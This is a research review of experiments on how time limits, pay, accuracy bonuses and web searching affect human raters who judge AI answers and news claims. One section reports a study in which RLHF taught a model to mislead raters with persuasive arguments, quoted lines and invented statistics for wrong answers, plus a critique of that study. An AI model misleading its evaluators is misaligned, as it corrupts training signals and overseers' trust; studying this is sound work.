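People believed false headlines more when they were hurried, but their belief in true headlines hardly changed. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline were about a third lower in the final answer than in the hurried first answer. For example, if 30% of hurried readers accepted a false headline, about 23% would accept it on reflection. In the pretest, which used politically neutral headlines, people also told true from false better when they had time.

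The experiment also tested a rival theory, that people use extra thinking time to defend what they already believe. If so, longer time limits could make raters worse, because a rater who believes a myth would spend the extra minutes finding reasons to keep believing it. Bago and colleagues found no sign of this. People rated headlines that suited their politics as more accurate than headlines that didn't, by the same margin whether or not they were hurried.

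This is only partly encouraging for anyone setting raters' time limits. Time to think helped people correct mistakes, presumably by letting them use what they already knew, but it did not reduce the influence of their politics. It may be just as little help to a rater who believes in the tongue map.

People who had first given a hurried answer were also still somewhat worse at telling true headlines from false ones in their final answer than people who had never been hurried, both on headlines that clashed with their politics and on neutral ones. A rater who skims two answers, picks a favorite and then uses the remaining minute to check may therefore check less open-mindedly than one who starts by checking.

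Two features of the experiment limit how far its result applies to raters. Bago and colleagues combined the deadline with the memory task, so they can't tell how much harm the deadline alone did. Seven seconds is also barely enough to read a headline, whereas even the shortest limits that Google's raters described left time to read at least part of an answer.

Time pressure doesn't worsen every kind of error. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found that it did not increase the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe repeated claims.

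### A limit that did no harm

Companies that test search engines pay people to judge whether a document is relevant to a query. *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) reports that these judgments improved when time was limited, with the best results at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

Eddy Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, gives a fuller account of the experiments. In the first, workers in the United States and India made 3,200 judgments with no time limit. Half of the judgments took 13 seconds or less, and three-quarters took less than 28 seconds, although a few took about ten minutes. The best judgments came from people who spent roughly 5 to 25 seconds. Those who answered almost at once or took the longest did worse.

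In the second experiment, the document disappeared after 30, 15, 7 or 3 seconds, and workers could still answer after that. Maddalena used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the combined judgments of five workers agreed with those of expert assessors. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Time to see the document | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
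|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 15 seconds | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 7 seconds | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 seconds | 0.39 | 0.35 |

*Without a limit, on a different set of documents, the figures were 0.50 and 0.47.*

The difference between 15 and 30 seconds was not statistically significant. Every worker saw the 30-second documents first and the 3-second ones last, so practice may have helped at the shorter limits. Maddalena attributes the low score at 30 seconds to workers still learning the task, and concludes that 3 and 7 seconds were usually too short.

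Maddalena suggests that a time limit might help because too much time invites distraction or attracts lazy workers. Someone who takes ten minutes over a document that others judge in 13 seconds is probably doing something else. A 30-second limit has little effect on typical workers, who don't need that long, and keeps the rest on task.

This is the main difference from the conditions described by Google's raters, who said they had two or three minutes for claims that took ten or more to verify. A limit longer than the task needs can improve attention, but a shorter one makes raters skip part of the task, usually the search.

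### What each result says about rating

The three experiments differ in where people had to look for the answer.

| Task | Where the answer is | Effect of hurry | Closest kind of rating work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a syllogism | In the argument on the screen | More reliance on belief, though not in every later study | Deciding whether a quoted source supports a claim |
| Judging a headline | In the reader's memory | More belief in false headlines | Judging a familiar claim without looking it up |
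| Judging a search result | In a document that people can skim | Little or no harm above about 15 seconds | Deciding whether an answer is on topic, clear or polite |

None of Maddalena's experiments required raters to find evidence elsewhere, which a rater must do to correct a false belief. His results may therefore mislead a company that applies them to fact-checking. In his thesis, the cost of a set of judgments is the time per judgment multiplied by the number of judgments per document, the number of documents and the rate of pay. A company with a fixed budget has to choose between many quick judgments and fewer slow ones. Quick judgments can be good value if people's errors are random.

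Many quick ratings are a bad bargain if raters share a false belief. Suppose a company can pay for 27 minutes of work on one pair of answers, and one answer contains a myth that 60% of raters believe. It could hire nine raters for three minutes each or three raters for nine minutes each. Assume that 10% of the quick raters check the facts, compared with 90% of the slow ones, and that 80% of checks succeed. The formula from the first section then predicts that a majority of the quick raters will choose the myth about 63% of the time, compared with less than 8% for the slow raters. The 10% and 90% figures are invented, and the result depends on them.

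### Three minutes for a 5,000-token passage

The experiment closest to real rating work had a time limit but did not vary it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model better at being right or only better at seeming right. For each question about a long passage, a language model chose one of two possible answers and argued for it. A rater then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage on the screen.

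The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. That is about 3,750 words, at the usual rate of about three words to four tokens. At the 240 words a minute assumed earlier for Google's raters, reading a passage of that length would take nearly 16 minutes. In the three minutes allowed, a rater would get through less than a fifth of it, with no time left for the question or the model's argument.

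The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues hired 45 raters on Upwork, gave them a trial of ten questions and kept 35, dropping people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Most of the raters described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. (Experiments that test such bonuses come in the next section.)

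Wen and colleagues trained the model in two ways, using a reward model that had learned either from people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question or from general votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. They also ran a programming version, in which ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and reward model | Judgments raters got wrong, before → after RLHF | Wrong answers raters accepted, before → after RLHF |
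|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Random guessing between the two answers would be wrong half the time. Before RLHF, the raters' error rate on the passages was only slightly lower than that, and it rose after the model's task-specific training. The model's accuracy hardly improved, but raters approved of its answers more often because its arguments for them were more convincing.

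Those error rates are high, but the study can't show how much the three-minute limit contributed to them, because Wen and colleagues gave no group of raters more time. The people who set the correct answers had unlimited time, but they also worked in groups and had no model trying to persuade them, so comparing them with the raters doesn't isolate the effect of time. The best evidence that the limit mattered is that raters used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, so they would probably have done better with more time.

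The programming results suggest that time was not the only problem. Of the 600 seconds allowed, the students spent an average of 540 on programs from the original model and 558 on programs from the trained one. They wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's programs but made more mistakes on them. Many of its faulty programs passed every test that a student wrote.

The errors also don't fit the definition of a belief-based judgment. One question was whether the Belphins, creatures in one of the stories, were robots or an alien race. No rater could have had an opinion about Belphins before starting. The correct answer was robots, but the trained model answered that they were aliens and quoted lines from the story, which a rater accepted as proof. Another answer, about academic publishing, contained invented statistics, and the rater who approved it cited those statistics as the reason.

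These raters had too little time to read the source and no prior belief to rely on, so they seem to have judged by how persuasive the argument was. On an ordinary factual question, a hurried rater is influenced by both belief and persuasion, and both can favor the same wrong answer, such as a fluent one that repeats a popular myth.

### The dispute over how the model was trained

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported serious problems with this work, which they had planned to build on. They found that the published code cut passages off after a few hundred tokens, so the model had not been reading them in full. They then had GPT-4o compare the short versions with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

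The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right, because neither it nor its reward model has the facts. In the replication, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed these faults and repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason step by step. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again, accuracy fell back to about the level of guessing. Even then, they didn't see the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy, so the change of model or prompting must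 account for part of the difference.

The critics did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how often this happens when a company trains a model properly.

The original researchers replied that shortening texts is common in popular training software. They agreed that leading labs could probably afford to train on full passages, but said many other companies might not. They said they had deliberately kept the story from the reward model to imitate realistic supervision, since people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but acknowledged that where to draw that line is debatable.

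This defense depends on what hurried people can do, and their own results count against it. Their raters had the story on the screen and three minutes to use it, and before RLHF they did somewhat better than chance. A reward model that isn't given the story is a cruder judge than those raters. The task-specific reward model was also trained on judgments from an earlier study with no time limit, so it was not copying hurried raters.

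The criticism weakens the comparison between the error rates before and after RLHF, but it affects the rates before RLHF much less. Whatever was wrong with the model's training, careful raters who saw the full passages and had a financial incentive to be right misjudged more than 40% of its answers before RLHF had made it any more persuasive.

### Settling for a good-enough answer

Satisficing means stopping at the first answer that seems acceptable instead of looking for the best one. Ghafouri and colleagues list it among the common problems with preference data. They argue that raters under time pressure may rely on rules of thumb or surface features of an answer instead of evaluating it carefully. They recommend realistic time allowances, a review of unusually fast work, and pay that does not penalize careful deliberation.

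This is a reasonable reading of the experiments above, though they did not test it by hurrying anyone. For a search result, settling for a good-enough judgment after 15 seconds works about as well as taking longer. For a headline it works a little worse, and for a 5,000-token passage it may be nearly worthless.

Outsiders can't easily test the argument on existing data either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that preference datasets often include timestamps but usually lack time spent per task, breaks and workload. Gaps between timestamps give a rough idea of speed, but they can't distinguish ten minutes of research from ten minutes away from the desk. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose, without running an experiment, that strain from shared working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction.

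A company could look for satisficing in its own data by showing a rater the same two answers twice, in opposite orders, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. A rater who picks a different answer the second time was probably responding to the layout or choosing the first acceptable answer. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of a rater's tasks adds about 5% to the cost.

Neither this test nor a review of fast work would catch raters who judge by what they already believe. A rater who is sure a myth is true will pick the same answer in either order, however long they take.

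## Experiments on pay by the task, by the hour and for accuracy

Suppose a company pays $0.50 per comparison. A rater who spends one minute on each, judging from what they already believe, finishes 60 an hour and earns $30. A rater who spends six minutes on each to check the facts finishes 10 and earns $5. The five extra minutes per comparison cost the rater $2.50 in lost pay.

Hourly pay removes the penalty for checking. At $15 an hour both raters earn the same, and the company pays $0.25 for the quick judgment and $1.50 for the checked one. But hourly pay doesn't reward accuracy either, so a rater who finds searching tedious has no financial reason to do it.

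An accuracy bonus gives raters a reason to check facts, but its effect depends on how much they expect to gain from checking. Suppose a rater paid $0.50 per task can't choose between two answers and expects a check to raise the chance of being right from 50% to 90%. The check adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of winning the bonus, so the bonus must be at least $6.25 to make up for the $2.50 in pay lost by checking. A rater who feels 95% sure of a myth, and expects a check to raise that to 99%, would need a bonus of $62.50. Under hourly pay, checking takes effort but doesn't reduce earnings, so a much smaller bonus might be enough.

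### Pay by the graph, the minute or the mark

*Volunteering vs. Work for Pay* (Mao, Kamar and colleagues, 2013) compared piece rates with pay for time on a difficult labeling job. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked for planets orbiting distant stars. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly, so workers drew boxes around possible dips in graphs of stars' brightness. Brightness also varies for other reasons, so a real dip can be hard to see. Some graphs contained simulated dips, whose locations the researchers knew.

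They randomly assigned 356 workers to one of three kinds of pay: 3.31 cents per graph, 8 cents per minute, or 1.97 cents per dip marked. Accuracy did not affect anyone's pay. The researchers had adjusted the rates after a pilot so that hourly earnings would be roughly equal. In the table, precision is the share of a group's marks that fell on real dips, and recall is the share of real dips that the group marked.

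| Pay | Hourly earnings | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per graph | $5.58 | 21 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| Per minute | $4.80 | 35 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Per mark | $4.80 | 28 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

Workers paid by the minute spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid by the graph, and did somewhat better on both measures. Some of the extra time was idle, as they were inactive for about 15% of their sessions, compared with 10% for the others. Workers paid by the graph missed the most dips in the hardest graphs, where a longer look was most likely to help.

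Workers paid for each mark reported more planets, but more of those planets did not exist. The workers may not have cheated, since Mao and colleagues had suggested beforehand that someone paid this way might "see" more dips in an ambiguous graph without being overtly dishonest. A company that paid raters for each factual error they reported would probably get more reports, including more false ones.

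Random assignment makes this better evidence about pay than the comparison of Anthropic's two labor pools, which differed in many other ways. But the whole graph was on the screen, and pay by the minute increased the time people spent looking at it by only about 13 seconds. The experiment doesn't show that raters paid by the hour would use the time to leave the page and search. WebGPT's raters were also paid by the hour, but they had sources in front of them as well.

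Piece rates can work well when bad work is easy to spot. Mao and colleagues cite the economist Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, a company that installs car windshields. Its productivity rose 44% when it switched from hourly wages to piece rates, and workers earned more. Safelite also had a policy that discouraged low-quality work. Bad ratings can be harder to spot, since a driver is likely to notice a leaking windshield but a comparison that a rater decided by belief may never be detected.

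### More money for the same task

Raising the piece rate widens the gap in hourly pay between the two raters in the opening example. At $1 per comparison, the quick rater earns $60 an hour and the careful one $10.

Mason and Watts (2009) tested higher piece rates on two Mechanical Turk tasks that workers could repeat as often as they liked. In one, according to The Penn Gazette, workers put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order, which is difficult when traffic moves slowly. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them any better. Mason and Watts suggested that this was due to anchoring, the tendency to judge an amount by the first figure one sees. Workers who received more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no more generously paid than the others.

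Workers did put in more effort when the company paid them only for completing a bundle of tasks than when it paid them for each one. Paying by the bundle does not reward accuracy, though, so it could equally encourage raters to get through more comparisons from memory.

### When a bonus improves the work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, investigated why some studies found that bonuses for good work helped and others found no effect. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $0.50 for a task and offered some groups a $1 bonus for reaching a set level of accuracy.

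In the first experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article into which the researchers had inserted 20 typos. Workers offered a $1 bonus if they found 75% as many typos as other workers did averaged 1.3 more than workers with no bonus. Giving everyone the extra $1 regardless of how many typos they found produced the same improvement, contrary to Mason and Watts's result, but cost $1.50 per worker instead of $0.97.

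Ho and colleagues think unconditional pay helped because workers never believed it was unconditional. On Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can refuse to pay for poor work, and a refusal also hurts the worker's approval rating. When the researchers guaranteed payment to anyone who found a single typo, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer typos than they did without the guarantee. In Mao and colleagues' planet-hunting experiment, some workers stopped early because they feared submitting bad work. The same fear could make raters more careful, but only about mistakes they expect the company to catch.

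A five-cent bonus had no noticeable effect, but across the range tested, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found. The wording of the target also mattered. Workers who had to find 25% of the typos that others found did better than those who had to find five, although 25% of the 20 typos is five. Workers didn't know how many typos there were, so "25%" may have sounded like more. A target of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some people gave up.

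The researchers then tried three other tasks and looked at whether workers who spent longer did better.

| Task | Did more time go with better work? | Did the $1 bonus help? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | Yes |
| Deciding whether two pictures were identical | Yes, 0.17 more correct pairs per minute | Yes, more than the same money paid unconditionally |
| Copying out handwriting | No | No significant effect |
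| Transcribing speech with heavy accents | No | No |

Ho and colleagues call the first two tasks effort-responsive, meaning that people who try harder do better. Workers already transcribed 95% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75% of the spoken words right, but trying harder usually doesn't help a person make out an unclear word.

Whether more effort improves fact-checking depends on the other working conditions. A rater who can search the web and has ten minutes will usually find more errors by trying harder. Without web access, extra effort is less likely to help. An accuracy bonus may therefore be wasted unless the company also gives raters enough time and lets them search. Wen and colleagues' raters, who had three minutes for each long passage, made many mistakes despite earning extra for correct judgments.

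Ho and colleagues suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and plotting accuracy against time spent to see whether a bonus is worth offering. That pilot could mislead for fact-checking. If no raters search, the slower ones are only reading more slowly, so the plot may show no benefit from time even though a search would have found the answer.

### Paying people to judge news correctly

The bonuses most like a reward for checking facts come from studies of political news. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged whether headlines were accurate. The first experiment used eight true and eight false headlines, and half of each set appealed more to Democrats and half to Republicans. Some participants could earn $0.50 for matching the verdicts of nonpartisan fact-checkers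 on 13 headlines, or $1 for matching them on 15.

In the first experiment, the bonus raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16. It also reduced partisan bias by 31%, measured as how much more people believed headlines that suited their side than headlines that didn't. Nearly all the improvement came from true headlines that favored the other party, where the bonus raised acceptance from 38% to 52%. When Rathje and colleagues pooled the four experiments, the bonus raised belief in all eight true headlines and did not significantly lower belief in any of the false ones.

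This could still help when raters compare a true answer with a false one. A rater who becomes more willing to accept an unwelcome truth may choose it even if the myth seems as plausible as before. But the gain came mostly from headlines that people resisted for political reasons. Raters who doubt that the whole tongue can taste sweetness do so because they learned otherwise, not because of politics.

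In the fourth experiment, instead of being offered a bonus, some participants read a short text about how much people value accuracy and learned that they would get feedback on their answers. This raised their belief in true headlines from the other side by 63% as much as the bonus did, but it didn't significantly improve their overall ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

A bonus for accuracy can persuade people to admit what they already suspect, but it helps less when they sincerely believe something false. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) wrote 20 short messages based on academic findings that few people would know and reversed half of them to make them false. In the first study, 350 participants judged the messages, some for a flat fee and others for a fee plus ten cents for each right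 answer, minus ten cents for each wrong one. The bonus cut the partisan gap in what people believed by about a third. The second study, on a different platform, raised the stakes to $1.50 gained or lost per answer, and the gap shrank by only 22%. Participants on a flat fee accepted 51% of the falsehoods that suited their politics, compared with 45% for those who could gain or lose $1.50.

In their third study, participants who doubted a message could avoid risk by rating it false, which neither earned nor lost money. Even when the penalty for a wrong endorsement was three times the reward for a right one, people still endorsed many falsehoods that suited them. The researchers conclude that participants held many of these beliefs with confidence.

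These participants worked online and could have searched the web. Stein and colleagues cannot rule out that some did, but they would have expected searching to shrink the partisan gap far more than they observed. Either few people searched, even though a right answer paid $3 more than a wrong one, or their searches failed, which is possible because the messages were new and the evidence was in academic journals. Either explanation is discouraging for a company that hopes a bonus alone will make confident raters check.

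### Correcting an AI's suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested an accuracy bonus on work closer to an AI rater's. Each of their 2,784 participants saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether the figure given with each table was correct. The figures were presented as extracted by an AI, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in some. Everyone earned £1.95, and half the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would get another £0.75.

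The £0.75 bonus did not make people more accurate. Beck and colleagues suggest that participants were already doing their best and were limited by the difficulty of the task. The kinds of error people caught fit this explanation, since a bonus doesn't help people apply rules they don't understand. Participants caught 82% of figures with the wrong digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules.

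But the researchers also say the bonus may have been too small or have seemed out of reach. A participant with an average chance of reaching the top 10% could expect 7.5 pence from it, under 4% of the basic pay. Ho and colleagues had found that small bonuses have no effect, so the experiment can't show that a larger or more attainable bonus would have failed. The evidence on effort is mixed. Time spent on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy, but slower people were more accurate after the researchers accounted for participants' other characteristics.

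In another part of the experiment, Beck and colleagues required some participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, without changing their pay. Those participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. When the payment per task is fixed, attaching extra work to one answer lowers the effective pay for choosing it. A rating form that asks for a source only when a rater marks a claim false would discourage people from reporting errors in the same way.

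### A contract that pays for care

Contract economics can help work out what a bonus should reward. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a mathematical model of raters who compare pairs of AI answers. With probability *η* (eta), a rater considers a pair carefully, and their choice follows the preferences of the wider population. Otherwise they flip a coin. If a share *p* of the population prefers the first answer, the rater chooses it with probability *ηp* + (1 − *η*)/2.

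The company wants a high *η* but can't observe it, and rating carefully takes effort, so the company has to measure something related to *η* and pay for that. One option is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. In three of the four datasets Liu and colleagues examined, most pairs were close calls, and an expert would have to inspect roughly 100 to 500 pairs per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones. They point out that a company that can afford this could have the experts do the rating instead.

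Like Ghafouri and colleagues, they propose showing raters some pairs twice. A careless rater's two answers match half the time, by chance. A careful rater repeats the first answer, except with a small probability *δ* (delta) of answering at random the second time. If a rater is careful with probability *η* (eta), the expected share of matching answers is 1/2 + *η*(1 − *δ*)/2. With *δ* = 0.1, the expected share is 77% for a rater who is careful 60% of the time and 93% for one who is careful 95% of the time.

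The company can then pay a fixed bonus to raters who match often enough, or raise pay steadily with the share of matches. Liu and colleagues prove that steadily rising pay gets closer to the ideal, in which the company can see *η* directly. As the number of repeated pairs *n* grows, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* under rising pay, but only to 1/√(*n* log *n*) under the bonus. Doubling *n* halves the shortfall under rising pay and cuts it by about 30% under the bonus. The bonus gives raters little reason to improve if their score is far above or below the cutoff.

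This design makes sense for matters of taste, the subject of the model. Liu and colleagues assume that comparisons typically have no true answer. But when two answers differ on a fact, a rater who judges from belief still counts as careful by their definition. A careful rater who has always believed that people use only 10% of their brains will sincerely choose that answer every time.

Suppose 60% of the population believes the myth and nobody checks. If raters follow their beliefs in a share *η* of comparisons and flip a coin in the rest, the myth wins 0.6*η* + 0.5(1 − *η*) of them, or 0.5 + 0.1*η*. If the contract raises *η* from 0.6 to 0.95, the myth's share rises from 56% to 59.5%, and its score advantage in the reward model rises from 0.24 to 0.38. The extra care the company paid for makes the model's training signal worse, because the coin flips had been diluting the false belief.

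Raters who believe the myth still pass the test of repeated pairs, and this contract pays them the full bonus. A rater who answers from belief the first time and looks the claim up before the second gives two different answers and loses pay. To design a contract that rewards checking, the model would have to include checking as a third way to handle a pair, one that takes more effort than careful thinking, and the company would need a measure that distinguishes checking from careful thinking.

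### Who writes the answer key

Gold labels are the obvious measure. But the company has to produce them, and any mistakes in them become mistakes it pays for.

Ho and colleagues inserted the typos themselves, so they knew where they were. Rathje and colleagues relied on professional fact-checkers, and Beck and colleagues on experts who had labeled the tables in two stages. Questions from AI users rarely come with answers established in advance, and the cheapest substitute is the raters' own majority vote. If 60% of raters believe a myth and nobody checks, a majority vote of five raters makes the myth the gold label about 68% of the time.

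If the company in the opening example added a $1 bonus for matching such labels, a rater who believes the myth and answers in a minute would average about $71 an hour on questions like this one. A rater who takes six minutes and always finds the truth would average about $8. The bonus would increase the quick rater's earnings from six times the careful rater's to nearly nine times.

Paying people to match one another has the same weakness. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested fourteen social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk and found that workers performed best when their pay depended on predicting their fellow workers' answers. That helps if the crowd is usually right, since it encourages people to think before answering. On the brain question, however, a rater who knows the truth would match a randomly chosen believer or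 non-believer 40% of the time by choosing the truth and 60% of the time by choosing the myth. Raters who better understand what other people believe therefore have a stronger reason to choose an answer they know is false.

Expert labels can also go out of date. Stein and colleagues scored a message saying that the number of undocumented migrants had declined using research that was accurate some years earlier, but the trend had since changed. A participant who knew about the change could have lost $1.50 for a correct answer.

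A company can avoid some of these problems by basing the scored questions on misconceptions that reference works have already corrected, attaching the evidence to each gold label, and mixing these questions in with ordinary ones. The bonus then rewards raters who check, as long as they can't tell which questions count. But hiding a few scored questions among many weakens the incentive. If only one comparison in 20 carries the bonus, the undecided rater from the opening example would need $125 on that comparison, instead of $6.25 on every one, to make up for the time spent checking them all. Paying by the hour as well would compensate for most of that time.

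Raters will still find mistakes in the gold labels, and a plain accuracy bonus rewards them for learning and repeating those mistakes. A company could instead let raters challenge a label by submitting a source, and pay them when the challenge succeeds.

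## Experiments on letting raters search the web

Even a rater with enough time and fair pay can look up a false claim and find a page that repeats it. Researchers have tested whether searching helps by asking ordinary people to judge news articles with and without searching the web. One team found that people who searched agreed more closely with journalists, while another found that they believed more false stories.

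### Searchers agreed more with journalists

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, collected 374 articles and analyzed 368 of them, because the other six had gone offline. US workers on Mechanical Turk rated how misleading each article was on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions:

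- **No research.** Workers opened the article and rated it, for $0.50.
- **Individual research.** Workers searched for evidence for or against the article, pasted in their search terms and a link to the best evidence, and then rated it, for $1.
- **Collective research.** Workers opened up to four links that the searchers had submitted, picked the best one and then rated the article, also for $1. The links were the most popular ones among liberals, moderates, conservatives and everyone together.

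In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated every article. Four journalists, who also had to search, rated the articles too. The researchers averaged the ratings of a panel of workers and measured how well the averages correlated with a single journalist's ratings, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The ratings of any two journalists correlated at 0.65 on average, so the experts did not fully agree with each other.

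| | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one worker with a journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | More than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | More than 54 | 15.2 | More than 54 |
| Correlation between liberals' and conservatives' averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

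A group of about 15 workers who did their own web searches predicted a journalist's ratings as well as three other journalists did. Without research, even 54 workers predicted the ratings less well than two journalists did.

Searching also narrowed the partisan gap, but only for some articles. On political stories that Facebook's software had flagged as worth checking, the correlation between liberals' and conservatives' ratings rose from 0.69 to 0.81. On a separate set of popular news stories, it stayed at 0.83. Conservatives gained the most accuracy, measured by how many raters it took to match one journalist. Without research, 18 conservatives could not match one journalist, but after searching, five or six could. Liberals needed about four raters without research and two with it. Resnick and colleagues could not tell whether the liberals were better judges or shared more of the journalists'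 politics.

Workers who reviewed other people's links showed the smallest partisan gap, but large panels of them were less accurate than panels of searchers. Resnick and colleagues suggest that reading the same pages led workers to the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove. WebGPT's raters faced a similar risk because everyone who judged an answer saw the passages the model had picked.

The workers who stayed in the search condition may also have been more diligent from the start. About 41% of those assigned to do no research passed qualification, compared with 28% of those assigned to search, partly because more people gave up on the longer task. Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that this selection effect could explain some of the improvement.

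### Searchers believed more false stories

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments on popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites. Participants could call an article's central claim true, call it false or misleading, or say they could not tell. The correct answer was the most common verdict among about six professional fact-checkers.

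The researchers asked the searchers to find evidence from another source and paste in a link to the best evidence they found. In two experiments, one group searched and another did not. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who called an article true.

| Experiment | Who judged, and when | False articles | True articles |
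|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within 48 hours of publication | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within 48 hours | +7.1 | +2.1 (not significant) |
| 3 | Same people before and after searching, three to five months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 stories within 72 hours | +6.7 | +3.0 (not significant) |
| 5 | Separate groups, within 72 hours, with Google results recorded | +10.7 | +15.0 |

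In the first experiment, about 36% of searchers believed a false article, compared with 30% of the others, an increase of 5.7 points. In the second, 17.6% of people who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed their answer to false.

Some people might change their minds on a second reading even without searching, and the experiments that asked the same people twice had no control group to test for this. The experiments with separate groups don't have this problem, and they also found that searching increased belief in false articles.

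The fact-checkers often disagreed, and the effect was weaker on articles they agreed were false. When the researchers kept only the articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind, the effect was in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies they rechecked.

*Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* (2023), a companion study by the same team, found that encouraging people to search raised the share who called true articles true by 7.1 points and the share who called false articles true by 5.9 points. The share who called false articles false did not change, so the increase in people believing false articles must have come, on balance, from those who would otherwise have said they could not tell. The design and figures are so close to those of the first experiment above that the two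 may share data, so the companion study should probably not count as an independent replication.

The companion study also tested whether people were just looking for support for their own politics. If so, searching should have raised belief in a false article most among people whose politics matched it. Searching raised belief by 9 points in that group and by 12 points among people whose politics clashed with the article, a difference that was not statistically significant.

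### How a search goes wrong

Aslett and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which a search engine has few reliable pages to return. A false story often uses phrases that reliable outlets don't, and low-quality sites copy stories from one another, so someone who searches for the story finds several pages that seem to confirm it.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded the Google results that searchers saw. When people searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one link to an unreliable news site, compared with 15% when they searched about a true one. Belief in false articles rose among people for whom at least a tenth of the links were unreliable. It did not rise among people who saw only very reliable sites, but they were no better at rejecting false articles than participants who had not searched. The researchers did not randomly assign people to reliable or unreliable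 results, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

The wording of a search strongly affected its results. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of those searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of the others. When one false article warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included the phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches that mentioned famine without "engineered" never did. People with less digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline or address.

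A hurried rater could easily do the same with a sentence from an AI answer. Searching for the user's question instead would probably return a fairer set of results, but none of these experiments tested that with AI answers.

In *Fake News and True News Assessment*, Baiyere, Bauer and colleagues found that evidence chosen for its quality raised people's accuracy by 6 to 7 points on true and false claims. Evidence that was irrelevant or only on the same topic could make people worse at recognizing true claims. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of 104 people who watched misleading videos, searching the internet made the videos seem less credible. Aslett and colleagues found the opposite for COVID-19 articles.

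### Why the two teams got different results

The age of the stories does not seem to explain why the two studies' results differ. Resnick and colleagues' workers rated articles weeks or months after publication, when corrections had had time to appear, while most of Aslett and colleagues' participants judged fresh news. But Aslett and colleagues' third experiment used articles that were three to five months old, and searching still raised belief in the false ones. Many of the articles in that experiment were probably also in Resnick and colleagues' study, which took about 165 of its articles from a team that included Aslett. The team had gathered them over nearly the same weeks as the articles in the third experiment, and people judged both sets in the spring of 2020.

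Both teams asked searchers to submit a link, so that requirement does not distinguish the studies either, though Aslett and colleagues let people type "No Evidence" instead.

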